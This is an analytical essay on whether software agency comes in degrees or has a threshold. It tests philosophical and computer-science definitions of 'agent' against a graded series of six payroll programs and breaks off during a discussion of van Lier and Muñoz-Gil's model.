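# Is agency in software a matter of degree or of crossing a threshold?

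## What is being asked when a program is called an agent

An agent is a system that can act, and agency is the capacity to act. Adult humans have that capacity, most people would say dogs do too, and nobody thinks gravel does. Software is harder to classify. Computer scientists were already calling some programs agents in the early 1990s, and companies now sell language models as agents, but people who use the word disagree about what a program must do to count as acting rather than just running. They also disagree about whether a program becomes an agent at a definite point, when it gains some particular feature, or whether programs are only ever more or less like agents. A third possibility is that a program must meet some minimum to be an agent, but can have more or less agency beyond that.

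### Six payroll programs

Payroll software is a useful test case because nobody is tempted to imagine a mind in it. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, tested definitions of "agent" on a payroll program, and a series of such programs makes the dispute easier to follow. Suppose a company pays its staff at the end of each month, and its programmers write six versions of its payroll program, each building on the one before.

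1. A clerk starts the program. It reads the hours worked and the pay rates, works out the wages, sends payment orders to the bank and stops. It keeps nothing from the run.
2. The program also keeps a ledger. Each run adds the payments it ordered, and the next run reads them, for instance to work out each employee's pay for the year so far.
3. Before it stops, the program sets the date of its next run. The clerk no longer has to start it.
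4. The program reads the bank's report of failed payments and acts on it. If a payment bounces, the program tries again after two days; after three failures it emails the employee to ask for new account details.
5. The program rewrites its own rule for failures. It records which delays led to successful payments at which banks, and replaces the two days with whatever has worked best.
6. A language model takes the place of the hand-written rules. It has a standing goal (everyone gets the right pay on time), tools for using the bank, the staff records and email, a memory file, and a timer that wakes it every hour.

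Three software terms cover most of the differences. State is the information a program holds at a given moment. Program 1 has state while it runs, such as the wage bill so far, and loses it when it stops. Program 2's ledger is persistent state because it stays on disk between runs and later runs use it. The ledger lists what the program told the bank to pay, which may differ from what arrived.

A scheduler is a part of the operating system that keeps a list of programs and starts each one at its listed time. A clerk could add the payday entry to this list, but Program 3 adds it itself, which is self-scheduling. The bank would notice no difference between the two arrangements.

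In a feedback loop, a program's output changes something outside it, and the effects of that change return as input that alters what the program does next. A thermostat and a heater form such a loop. Program 4 forms one with the bank, and it uses earlier results to choose what to do next, which is outcome feedback. But its rule stays the same however badly the rule performs. In Program 5 the results also change the rule, which is adaptation, so the same bounced payment can be treated differently in June and in December. The distinction between outcome feedback and adaptation is less clear than it looks, since Program 5 stores its delay as a number in a file, and one could describe it as Program 4 with a bit more memory.

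Program 6 uses a language model, which is a program that has been trained on a great deal of text and produces text in reply to its input. An ordinary program calls the model in a loop. The model writes what to do next, the ordinary program carries that out with the tools, and the result goes into the model's next input. Engineers call the whole arrangement a language-model agent and the timer a heartbeat. They use "agent" as a trade term, and calling the arrangement an agent doesn't establish whether it acts.

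### Doing and happening

Philosophers usually begin with the everyday contrast between what happens to you, such as being knocked down by a gust of wind, and what you do, such as getting back up. In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022), Ferrero finds the same contrast in other animals, such as a hummingbird drinking nectar or a dog chasing a ball. He points out that it matters in practice, because it would be a mistake to dodge a dog as if it were a flying ball. Ferrero treats agency as a capacity that a being can have without using it, so someone who is briefly unconscious is still an agent. By the same reasoning, a payroll program's inactivity between paydays does not by itself rule it out as an agent.

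Something can be active without acting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, a fire is active with respect to the log it burns, but ants building a nest act in a sense in which the fire does not. A person who knits a sweater does something further, intentionally and for reasons. All six programs have at least the fire's kind of activity, since money moves because the program ran. The open question is whether any of them acts in the sense that the ants do. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains of a person's raising her arm once one takes away the arm's upward movement. Similarly, one can ask whether anything is left of the fact that Program 4 paid the staff if one subtracts the fact that money reached their accounts because of some electrical activity in a computer.

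What a program does may be only the result of someone else's action. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes a woman who uses her right arm to push her paralysed left arm. The left arm's movement is only a result of her action, which is moving the right arm. The clerk who starts Program 1 seems much like this woman, with the program in place of the paralysed arm. The comparison fits Program 6 less well, because it may send a payment at three in the morning that no clerk has thought of. People who ask whether a program is an agent largely want to know whether the result of someone else's action has at some stage become the program's own action.

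Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that acting does not always require deliberation or intentions, and his example was a spider. The lecture notes *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* reconstruct his reasoning in steps. There is a contrast between what a spider does and what merely happens to it, and the same contrast exists in human life. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate, so intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders, and therefore it cannot explain it in people either. If that is right, it counts against the standard theory of action, on which a movement is an action because the right mental states caused it. It also removes one quick reason for denying that software can act. But on Frankfurt's own account, action is behaviour under an agent's guidance, and someone would still have to show that a payroll program guides anything in the way a spider guides its legs. The premise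 most open to attack is that the contrast is the same in spiders and people. Ferrero leaves undecided whether richer kinds of agency merely add powers to simpler kinds or transform them, and if they transform them, the human contrast might be fundamentally different from the spider's.

The way people use the word "agency" will not settle the question, because it has several senses. Philosophers mostly use it for the performance of intentional actions, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* also records a very broad sense in which anything that causes a change is an agent. Some philosophers now also accept a minimal agency in beings that have no mental representations (inner states that stand for things in the world).

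Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's computer science textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Schulte's *Intelligent Agents* illustrates this definition with a human's eyes and hands and a robot's cameras and motors. Recent writing about AI often uses the word more narrowly. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes agents as systems that plan, reason and use tools to complete real tasks.

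These senses differ enough that two people can agree about everything Program 4 does and still disagree about whether it is an agent. A quick definition doesn't help. Ferrero observes that "the capacity to do things" explains nothing, and that "the capacity to make a difference" would make the sun an agent because it causes sunburn.

Agency is also distinct from intelligence, consciousness and moral responsibility, which adult humans have as well. Intelligence is skill at working out what to do. A program that runs once and stores nothing may have plenty of it, while a spider needs very little to cross a table. Consciousness, as *Borderline consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) uses the word, is having experiences, such as the mild pain of a pinched hand, and one can ask whether a program acts without asking whether it feels anything. Moral responsibility is being answerable for what one does,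 and it and action can each occur without the other: a dog that chases someone acts but owes nobody a justification, while the law can hold a person responsible for negligence in which, as *Philosophy of action applied to ethics and law* (Hornsby, 1998) notes, nothing they did or failed to do was intentional.

### Four possible answers

English adjectives already show most of the distinctions needed in the dispute. In *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, the linguists Kennedy and McNally (2005) sort adjectives by whether they allow degrees and by what sets the cut-off for applying them.

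If agency is a threshold property, then "agent", like "extinct", does not come in degrees. It would be odd to call Program 6 more of an agent than Program 5 if both had crossed the threshold, just as it is odd to call dinosaurs more extinct than spotted owls. On this view, one added feature somewhere in the series turns a non-agent into an agent, and people who hold this view disagree about which feature that is. The underlying process can still be gradual, just as water cools little by little before it freezes.

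If agency is a graded property, "agent" works more like "expensive". Program 6 has more agency than Program 3, which has more than Program 1, and no step between them is a threshold. People who hold this view can still call a program simply "an agent", but context then sets the cut-off. In Kennedy and McNally's example, the Mars Pathfinder mission is expensive compared with other things named Pathfinder, but not compared with other missions to outer space. Similarly, Program 4 might count as an agent compared with payroll programs but not compared with animals.

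The payroll series makes this second view look more natural than it should, because it adds its features in one fixed order. The programmers could have built a version that learns from failed payments but runs only when the clerk calls it. Program 3, by contrast, chooses its own dates and never learns. If agency is several separate dimensions, each with its own scale, there may be no answer to which program has more of it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the same difficulty with calling behaviour "intelligent", where speakers have to settle which qualities matter and how to weigh them before they can argue about where to draw a line.

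The mixed view holds that agency has a minimum threshold and comes in degrees above it. The words "bent" and "awake" work this way. A rod with the slightest bend is bent, and another rod can be more bent. Schwitzgebel compares this to money, since one can have a little or a lot, but having any differs from having none. On this view Program 1 might have no agency, while Programs 4 and 6 both have some and Program 6 has more. Schwitzgebel himself rejects the corresponding view of consciousness, partly because no real animal seems a good candidate for the bare minimum. A lizard, if it is conscious at all, presumably has more than one faint speck of experience. This objection is weaker for software, because a programmer can build as minimal a case as she likes, so anyone who believes in a threshold for programs ought to be able to produce one that only just crosses it.

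We may not be able to choose among these answers in advance. Lee (2023) argues in *Degrees of Consciousness* that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, and agency looks similar. Flexibility plainly comes in degrees, but if acting requires having a goal of one's own rather than flexibility, it is much less obvious that a program could partly have one.

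### Heaps and cut-offs

One might try to refute the threshold view more directly by filling the gaps in the series. The programmers could add versions between Program 4 and Program 5: one that switches between two fixed delays, one that chooses among ten, one that lengthens the delay by a minute after each failure, and so on until neighbouring versions differ by a single line of code. No single line seems enough to turn a non-agent into an agent, so, the argument goes, there is no threshold.

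This is the paradox of the heap, traditionally credited to Eubulides of Miletus, around 400 BCE. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science presents it as three statements that each seem true: ten thousand grains make a heap, adding or removing one grain never changes whether a collection is a heap, and one grain does not make a heap. But if 9,999 grains are removed one at a time, the first two statements imply that the one remaining grain is a heap, which contradicts the third. Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning fails, and according to Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, many of the proposed theories require a radical rethink of classical logic and language. The reasoning clearly fails somewhere, because heaps exist and a single grain is not one. The same small steps would show that Program 6 is no more an agent than Program 1, or that Program 1 is as much an agent as Program 6,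 depending on where one starts. People who think agency comes in degrees should not want this argument either, because it leaves no difference in agency between the two programs.

Actual doubtful cases are better evidence than the paradox, but how much better depends on the source of the doubt. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people cannot tell by looking at a boy whether he is obese, but his mother can calculate his body mass index and check whether it exceeds 30. That test leaves doubtful cases of its own, some of which further tests may settle. Most borderline cases are like this, borderline only relative to one way of checking. Someone who watches only the payments may be unsure whether Program 5 has changed its rule, but could find out by reading the stored rule. Only a case that no possible check could settle is evidence against a sharp boundary, and even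 then some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot discover. That position is controversial because it implies that there is an exact height at which a man becomes tall. A believer in thresholds does not need it, because a narrow zone of doubt would be enough. Schwitzgebel notes that freezing water passes through intermediate states if one looks closely enough, and nobody concludes that ice is just very cold water.

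A sharp definition, on the other hand, proves very little. We can replace the vague word "tall" with "taller than 173 cm", but nothing else about people changes at that height. Similarly, someone could define an agent as a program that writes its own entry in the scheduler. Program 2 would then fail, Program 3 would pass, and almost no cases would be doubtful. Yet if the clerk types in a standing entry for Program 2, the two programs pay the same people on the same days.

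Freezing is a real boundary because so much else changes with it. Ice, unlike water, can be cut into blocks and will hold up a coin. Schwitzgebel uses this to pose a dilemma for anyone who draws a perfectly sharp line around consciousness. If many other things change at the line, observers should be able to find them, but if hardly anything else does, it is hard to see why the line matters. Anyone who puts the threshold for agency at Program 3 or Program 5 can fairly be asked to show what else changes there, such as how far an observer can predict the program or what it gets done unsupervised.

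## Checklists from computer science that separate agents from other programs

To tell agents apart from other programs, computer scientists usually write a list of conditions. A programmer can check these by reading the code and watching the program run, without first settling whether software has beliefs or intentions. A good list would also set a threshold that matters in practice, because programs that meet its conditions would need different testing or supervision from the rest. Franklin and Graesser, for example, wrote their list to separate agents from programs such as payroll software.

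### Franklin and Graesser's definition

They start from cases they regard as clear: humans, most other animals, some mobile robots, programs that "live" in operating systems and databases, and simulated creatures in artificial worlds. They then derive a five-part definition of an autonomous agent from what these cases have in common.

- The system is in an environment and is part of it.
- It senses that environment and acts on it, without needing anyone else to feed it input or to interpret and use its output.
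- It does this over time.
- It pursues its own agenda.
- What it does now can affect what it senses later.

Whether a system is an agent depends partly on its environment. A robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in a place without light, so the same machine can stop being an agent when the lights go off. The requirement that an agent have its "own agenda" is less demanding than it sounds, because goals that somebody else designed into the system count as well as evolved drives. A payroll program that exists to pay the staff therefore has its own agenda, even though the company chose it. Many people who doubt that software can act would object to counting such goals as the program's own, although the definition includes them.

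Franklin and Graesser allow that an ordinary payroll program senses the world through its input and acts on it through its output. But they say it isn't an agent, because its output would not normally affect what it senses later, and because it runs once and then stops until it is called again. They think one or both of these reasons exclude most ordinary programs. A program's task doesn't determine whether it is an agent. A spell checker attached to a word processor typically isn't one, but a spell checker that monitors typing and corrects mistakes on the fly might be.

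The word "normally" matters because Program 1's output can sometimes affect its later input. If the program underpays someone in June and she resigns, the file of hours it reads in July will be different. Franklin and Graesser presumably want to ignore accidental effects like this one, but they give no rule for distinguishing them from the effects that count.

### The payroll programs under this definition

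Program 1 fails on both grounds. Program 2 is harder to classify because of its ledger. If the ledger is part of the program's environment, what the June run writes in it changes what the July run senses. If the ledger is part of the program, the July run remembers those entries rather than senses them, so nothing the program did has affected its later sensing.

The definition doesn't settle which description is right. One of Franklin and Graesser's own examples is Sumpy, a program that compresses and backs up files in a Unix file system. Those files are clearly part of its environment because they are what it works on, whereas Program 2 keeps its ledger for its own use, much as a person keeps a notebook. The programmers could move the ledger from a separate file into the program's own file without changing any payments, and it would be odd if that changed whether the program was an agent.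 Franklin and Graesser do say that a system is an agent or not only with respect to some environment, so they could accept both verdicts, each for a different choice of boundary between the program and its environment.

One could also repair the definition by counting only effects that pass through something the program does not control. Reading the ledger gives Program 2 no new information, because the ledger contains only what the program put there, whereas the bank's report to Program 4 can show that a payment bounced. This change classifies both programs sensibly, but it adds to the definition and needs an account of what a program controls.

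Franklin and Graesser raise a case close to Program 3. Discussing an IBM definition that requires "some degree of independence", they wonder whether it could include a payroll program, then ask, "What if it called itself on a certain day of the month?" They don't answer. Under their own definition, the answer depends on what counts as continuing over time. They explain this in one place as being a continuously running process, which would exclude Program 3 and also Program 6, which stops between its hourly wake-ups. That seems too strict, because operating systems pause running programs many times a second to share the processor, and nobody thinks those pauses matter.

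A looser reading is that the activity must carry on without someone restarting it. Program 3 then continues over time and Program 2 does not. But Program 2 would also continue if the clerk typed a standing entry into the scheduler, so under this reading a program qualifies by having such an entry, no matter who wrote it.

Program 4 meets every condition on the looser reading, because it acts on the bank and receives the bank's reports in return. Programs 5 and 6 meet them for the same reason. The threshold falls at Program 3 if the ledger counts as part of the environment, and at Program 4 if it doesn't.

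Franklin and Graesser accept that a thermostat also qualifies as an agent. They place it at the low end of a range with humans at the high end, because it senses very little, can do only one thing and needs hardly any machinery to decide when to do it. Program 4 is much like a thermostat, since both correct failures by fixed rules. Franklin and Graesser concede that their class of agents is too large to be useful, and they suggest narrowing it with properties such as learning, mobility or communication. These properties sort agents into kinds, so being mobile does not make something more of an agent.

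They do not expect the threshold to be sharp either. They think only mathematical concepts have sharp boundaries, and only because those concepts have no content. They offer a "mathematical style" definition but expect it to fail in borderline cases. Their position is closest to the mixed view, with a minimum that is very low and blurred.

### Two other definitions from 1995

Russell and Norvig give an even broader definition, under which an agent is anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it. Franklin and Graesser point out that if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, every program is an agent. On that reading, Program 1 is as much an agent as Program 6.

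Russell and Norvig can accept this result, because they present the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization" of what is an agent and what isn't. A railway planner can treat towns as points on a diagram without believing that towns are points. Similarly, a programmer may treat Program 1 as an agent if that helps her design it. It probably won't, because the rule that turns hours into wages already describes everything the program does. If this is all that "agent" means, there is no fact about Program 1 for the definition to get wrong, but we also can't use the definition to decide whether Program 1 acts.

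*Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) lists four properties of an agent. Autonomy means operating without direct intervention by humans or others, with some control over one's actions and internal state. Social ability means interacting with other agents, and possibly humans, through an agent-communication language. Reactivity means perceiving the environment and responding to changes in good time. Pro-activeness means taking the initiative in pursuit of goals rather than only responding to events.

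Pro-activeness is the hardest criterion to apply to the payroll series. Program 3 starts without anyone prompting it, which is a weak form of initiative, but it does the same thing every payday. When Program 4 emails an employee after three failed payments, one could call that initiative or a response to the third failure. Program 6 shows initiative more clearly. It might detect a week before payday that a new employee has given no bank details, and write to her before anything has gone wrong.

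Jennings and Wooldridge also define an agent more briefly, as a computer system that is situated in an environment and can act autonomously there to meet its design objectives. They admit that autonomy is hard to define. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, credits them with the first discussion of agency as a spectrum, because they contrast a weak notion of agency, consisting of the four properties, with a stronger one that adds human-like features such as belief, intention and obligation. With only two levels, this is barely a spectrum, but it does let someone accept that a program is an agent in the weak sense while denying that it is one in the strong sense.

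### Lists for the age of language models

The arrival of language-model agents prompted a second round of definitions. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, complains that the new vocabulary confuses buzzwords with established concepts. Bent makes a similar complaint, citing two papers from one conference. One uses a hierarchy of language models to make medical decisions, and the other trains systems by trial and error to complete tasks such as hide and seek. Both are about "agents", though their methods have little in common.

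Bent proposes three minimum requirements for agency. An agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment. It must be goal-directed, which for Bent includes planning and carrying out several steps. It must also keep some representation of its environment between interactions, and this representation must influence its decisions. Systems that meet the minimum can then differ along five graded dimensions, including learning and adaptation.

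Program 1 moves money, so it has the effect but lacks the persisting state. Programs 2 to 5 keep records, but none of them plans, unless following a rule like "wait two days and try again" counts as planning. Program 6 is the first to pass clearly, except perhaps on a strict reading. Bent also says that goals should adapt to the environment, and Program 6 changes only its plans, not its goal of paying everyone correctly and on time.

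Michael Bommarito, Jillian Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz divide their checklist into two tiers. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) adopts it in a scheme that organisations can use to rate the risk of their own AI systems. A system has minimal agency if it has a goal, perceives its environment and can affect it. It is an "agentic system" if it also perceives and acts in repeated cycles, modifies its behaviour in response to feedback, and has a defined stopping condition. Program 1 seems to have minimal agency, since it has a defined goal, reads the hours and pays the staff.

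The stopping condition is an odd requirement, because a runaway process doesn't seem any less of an agent for being unable to stop. Program 1 stops more reliably than any other program in the series, while Program 6's goal has no natural end, because there is always another payday. The requirement makes sense as engineering, since it describes an agent one would want to deploy, and *How to Design an AI Agent*, a book chapter on such systems in law and finance, attributes the difference between a reliable tool and a runaway process to design.

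Liu and colleagues also relax the list for systems that do not act on their environment, such as assistants that only retrieve information. Their scheme treats action as not applicable to these systems and gives them minimal agency for having a goal and perception. But if an agent is a system that can act, action is the one condition that cannot be waived.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) explicitly takes the mixed view that agency has a minimum, "a floor, not a score", and varies in degree above it. The floor has five elements, and a system that lacks any of them is not an agent, however capable it is.

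- Standing intent: commitments that persist and organise what the system does.
- Situated perception: a picture of its present circumstances.
- Significance appraisal: a judgement of how much those circumstances matter, given its commitments.
- Constrained selection: a choice among the behaviours it has permission for.
- Feedback with revision: changes to its own state in the light of what followed.

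Appraisal is the element that most clearly separates Program 6 from the others. Suppose two payments bounce overnight, one a small correction and the other a month's wages for someone who has written that her rent is due. Program 5 picks a delay for each according to the bank. Program 6 can read the message and deal with the wages first. In Ferreira's notation, each commitment has a readiness λ and can lead the system to act unprompted only when λ exceeds a threshold ϑ. This threshold rises when acting would be risky or intrusive and falls in an emergency. A thermostat's threshold is fixed, and it appraises nothing, so Ferreira places it below the floor.

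It also follows from Ferreira's account that a system woken by a timer can act on its own initiative if the timer only prompts it to judge whether anything needs doing, as Program 6's heartbeat does. This isn't so when the timer triggers the behaviour directly, because the timer has already fixed whether, when and how the system acts. Program 3's payday entry is a timer of this second kind, even though Program 3 wrote it. A system that acts only on command can still meet Ferreira's minimum.

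The weak point is that Ferreira allows each element to be only partly present. Program 4 treats a third failure as more serious than a first, and someone could call that a small amount of appraisal. Ferreira would probably reply that an element counts only for its role in organising behaviour, and that Program 4's limit of three is as fixed as a thermostat's setting. Even so, Ferreira's floor is only as definite as the minimum amount it requires of each element.

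In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) aims to make agency an organizing idea of the field, like the file or the process (a running program, as the operating system manages it). Foster's slogan is "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Agentic systems persist, decide when to act, pursue goals, and work in environments that nobody could fully specify in advance.

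The formal definition is a tuple (G, Π, M, E), where G is a goal, Π is a policy generator, M is memory that persists across interactions, and E is the set of available actions and observations. The important part is Π. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Ordinary software follows a policy that its programmers fixed beforehand, while a policy generator works out courses of action as the program runs.

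Foster uses Π to exclude Kubernetes operators, which are programs that manage other programs across many computers. An operator compares the actual state of the system with the desired state and applies known corrections when they differ. It persists, acts without prompting and responds to results, so it would pass Franklin and Graesser's test, as a thermostat does. Foster doesn't count it as an agent because its policy existed before any particular situation arose. Program 4 fails Foster's test for the same reason.

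Foster does not think the line is sharp, however. Fixed procedures shade into policies with adjustable parameters, then into planners, then into open-ended policy generators, and "agency" is the name for the far end. Program 5, which adjusts a single delay, is one step along this range. Foster also concedes that a language model in use is a fixed function from inputs to outputs, so whether the rule is fixed can't be what separates Program 5 from Program 6. The difference is that nobody had to list Program 6's courses of action or model its task in advance, which is partly a fact about the programmers.

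The table compares what the definitions require. The last column applies each one to the payroll series.

| Definition | Persistent state | Self-scheduling | Outcome feedback | First payroll program to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | No | No | No | 1 |
| Franklin and Graesser | No | No, but it must continue over time | Actions must affect later sensing | 3 or 4, depending on the ledger |
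| Wooldridge and Jennings | Control over internal state, whether or not it persists | Initiative, but not necessarily in timing | Must respond to changes | 4 or 6, depending on what counts as initiative |
| Bent | Yes | No | Goals must adapt to the environment | 6 |
| Bommarito model, minimal agency (in Liu and colleagues) | No | No | No | 1 |
| Bommarito model, agentic system (in Liu and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | 4 or 5, depending on what counts as modifying behaviour |
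| Ferreira | Yes | No | Yes, with revision | 6 |
| Foster | Yes | Among the four properties, but not in the tuple | Through observations and memory | 6 |

Self-scheduling is the least common condition, and only Foster includes anything like it. A program with a goal, a memory and a policy generator would satisfy the formal definition even if it ran only when someone called it.

Some form of feedback is far more common, but definitions differ on how much they require. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, separates agents, which operate in a closed loop with the environment, from fixed scripts, which do not revise their behaviour as observations change. *Mind the Gap* (2026) assembles a definition from the documentation of six AI developers that includes adapting to human feedback. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires an agent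 to maintain or update an internal state, but says only that it "may" learn from feedback when permitted.

Persistent state appears mostly in the recent lists, probably because the earlier and later lists were meant to exclude different things. Franklin and Graesser wanted to exclude payroll programs and spell checkers, which a memory requirement alone would not exclude. Bent and Foster want to exclude a bare language model, which keeps nothing between calls.

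### Whether the lists do more than stipulate

That pattern supports the objection that each author decides what to call an agent and then writes conditions to match. Franklin and Graesser partly concede this, since they suspect that every definition they surveyed, including their own, grew out of the examples its author had in mind. One of those definitions requires action in the real world, and so excludes software. Another covers only programs that hold dialogues and coordinate the transfer of information, and has almost nothing in common with the rest. Franklin and Graesser's own starting examples included software agents. Their method can show what such programs share with animals, but it can't show that the programs act, because they assumed that at the start.

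The lists also depend on words that are as disputed as "agent". *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) repeats a criticism by Barandiaran and colleagues that many definitions "rely on additional undefined terms" such as sensing, action and goal. For example, Babak Hodjat, the chief technology officer for AI at the IT company Cognizant, told Tech Brew (2025) that a generative AI system becomes an agent when it "begins to act on information to achieve a desired outcome". This doesn't help someone who is unsure whether Program 4 acts. Franklin and Graesser's condition is better because one can check whether a program's output affects its later input without deciding whether the output was an action. But that condition is also why the thermostat qualifies as an agent.

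Stricter lists exclude the thermostat, but they may also exclude too much. Bent's requirement of multi-step planning would probably exclude a spider crossing a table, even though a spider is a much better example of something that acts than most software is. Bent avoids this problem by using the word "agenticness" and expressly setting aside agency in the philosophical sense. This is reasonable, but it means the list cannot be evidence about whether Program 6 acts.

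Defenders of checklists can reply that a definition only has to be useful, and one is needed. *Lost in Definition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, says that the lack of a shared understanding of which systems are agentic undermines testing and evaluation in national security. A tester who knows that a system met Bent's three requirements has learned something about it, whether or not philosophers count spiders as agents.

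A list's usefulness has to be shown, though, and some lists make little difference even in their authors' own work. Liu and colleagues record whether a system has minimal agency or is fully agentic, but do not use this classification in the final risk rating. The rating depends on how much autonomy the system has and on twelve separate scores for matters such as memory, reversibility and access to sensitive data.

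Conditions that change how people have to deal with a program have the best claim to be more than stipulation. Feedback is one of them. Programmers can test Program 1 by running it on last year's files and checking the wages, but they can't test Program 4 that way, because the reports it receives depend on what it did earlier. A wrong retry one week can change what it has to handle the next. Foster identifies another such change at Program 6. Programmers can inspect a policy they wrote themselves before anyone uses it, but when a program generates its policy while running, there is no finished policy to inspect, so they have to evaluate the generator instead.

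These differences are real, and they appear at different points in the series. An engineer testing the programs needs to know about both, but gains nothing more from being told which one marks the start of agency.

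## Views that place the threshold at adaptation and learning

Program 4 has a ledger, a timer and the bank's reports, yet it keeps waiting two days after every bounced payment even if waiting two days has never worked. Some philosophers and scientists think this rigidity stops such a program from being an agent. In their view, memory and timers are not enough, and an agent's own past must change how it responds, though they disagree about which changes count.

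### Three classes of system

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, classify systems by how they process their input. They think most definitions of agency rely too much on behaviour, which can mislead. The best poker player may lose because of bad cards, and two systems may behave alike for very different reasons. They want a property of the mechanism that researchers could measure in both cultured nerve cells and computers.

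Class I systems respond in a fixed way and have no memory:

R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t)

Here I is the input, R is the output, ε is random noise that averages zero, and α is the gain, the factor by which the system scales its input. The gain may drift over time, but never because of the input, so anyone who knew the gain could work back from the output to the input, apart from the noise. An ordinary resistor is an example.

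Class II systems can have memory, but their rule is fixed:

R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

The transformation T may filter or reshape the input so much that nobody could recover it. T may also use an internal state, so that the output reflects past inputs as well as the present one, but the way it combines these inputs never changes. Kagan and colleagues suggest that blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they are not aware of seeing, may be an example.

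In Class III, the rule changes too:

Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

In the second equation, G computes the next transformation from the current one and the output just produced, so each output affects how the system treats its next input. As written, G does not take into account whether the output helped, so a device that became less sensitive each time it fired would fit both equations even if this made it useless. Kagan and colleagues accept that adaptation in their sense differs from learning, which improves performance towards a goal.

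They claim that Class III processing is necessary for agency but not sufficient. They are less consistent about how much more agency requires, since they also write that adaptivity "can be regarded as a minimal expression of agency".

They simulated one device for each class. The first is a "thermostatic switch" whose gain flips between two values. Despite its name, it switches at regular intervals set by a clock signal, regardless of the input. The second is an ideal memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current previously applied to it. The third, a "memristive bioreceptor", is a memristor that slowly adjusts the strength and baseline of the incoming signal, based on running averages of the device's own past activity.

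Kagan and colleagues fed each device an oscillating signal and plotted output against input. The switch produced two straight lines, one for each gain. The memristor produced a loop because the same voltage gave different currents depending on earlier input, and once it had settled, it retraced the same loop. The bioreceptor's loop kept shifting and changing shape during the last fifty seconds. The team also measured how long the output took to change sign after the input did. The switch had no delay, the memristor had a small, constant one, and the bioreceptor's grew steadily.

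These results show how memory and adaptation appear to an outside observer. They can't show that agency requires adaptation, because the team wrote the equations that gave each device its properties. That claim relies on the intuition that a thermostat merely reacts.

Program 4 seems to belong to Class II, because it treats a third failure differently from a first, but by a rule that never changes. Program 5 seems to belong to Class III, because the results of its retries change the delay it will use next time. *Feedback is central to agency* uses "adaptive" less strictly, applying it even to thermostats, and in that sense Program 4 would be adaptive too.

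### Whether a changing rule is only more memory

The suspicion that Program 5 is only Program 4 with a bit more memory applies to every Class III system. If we count the current transformation as part of the system's state, a single fixed rule maps the input and this larger state to the output and the next state. Program 5 always follows the same instruction, "wait the number of days in the file, then update the file". It therefore belongs to Class II or Class III depending on whether we count the number in the file as part of the state or part of the rule.

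Kagan and colleagues come close to answering this objection when they discuss the memristor. They admit that its transformation seems to change over time, because its resistance depends on an internal variable, η. They still put it in Class II because the form of its equations and their constants stay fixed. The same reasoning would put the bioreceptor in Class II, since its two adjustments vary but the equations that govern them keep the same form, and the constants that set their speed and targets never change.

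Conversely, one can argue that the memristor, the paper's model example of Class II, satisfies the paper's formal definition of Class III. In the memristor's equations, the current, which is the device's output, drives η up or down. The next value of η therefore depends on its present value and on the output, and η determines how the device will transform the next voltage. The two Class III equations have the same pattern.

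The classification of thermostats is also problematic. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, an engineering term for the same thing, under Class II. The distinction may reflect a difference in memory. A thermostat that switches the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 must store its last action to determine whether the heating should be on at 19, whereas one with a single cut-off needs no memory. But even the simpler kind fails the stated test for Class I, because nobody can work out a room's exact temperature from the heating being on.

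A defender might appeal to the difference in speed. The bioreceptor's adjustments are much slower than the changes in η, and it's natural to treat fast-changing quantities as state and slow-changing ones as part of the rule. The drifting loop does reveal this difference. But a device with a fixed rule and a very slow memory would also produce a drifting loop if the observer stopped watching before the loop settled. Speed comes in degrees, so this defence no longer provides a sharp line between the classes. It also lets whoever describes the system partly decide where the line falls, which is awkward for Kagan and colleagues, who reject the idea that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference.

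Programs 4 and 5 still differ, however anyone describes them. When a bank changes its procedures, Program 5 will eventually change its delay and Program 4 won't. But "its rule changes" is a poor description of this difference. A more informative one is that Program 5's later delays depend on how its earlier ones turned out, and tend to improve.

### A history that belongs to the individual

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, also start from a system's past, but they require much more of it. They defend a threshold against the philosophers Symons and Abumusab, who argued that it is more fruitful to study agency in terms of dimensions and degrees. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reply that having some agent-like qualities is categorically different from being an agent, because we treat the two differently. For example, people whose cat likes pushing things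 off tables stop leaving mugs there. We rely on machines but do not trust them, and a language model that is merely agent-like should still have fail-safes.

I don't think the way we treat things supports a sharp line, because trust comes in degrees too.

A company may let a new clerk approve small payments at first and larger ones after a year, but nobody concludes that she became an agent during that year.

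Their model has three factors. An agent's accessible history is what it has learned and achieved as an individual. Its adaptive repertoire is the set of ways it can interact with its surroundings, and learning can extend this set. Its environment is everything outside it. These factors influence what the agent does and which goals it forms, and its actions and goals in turn change the factors.

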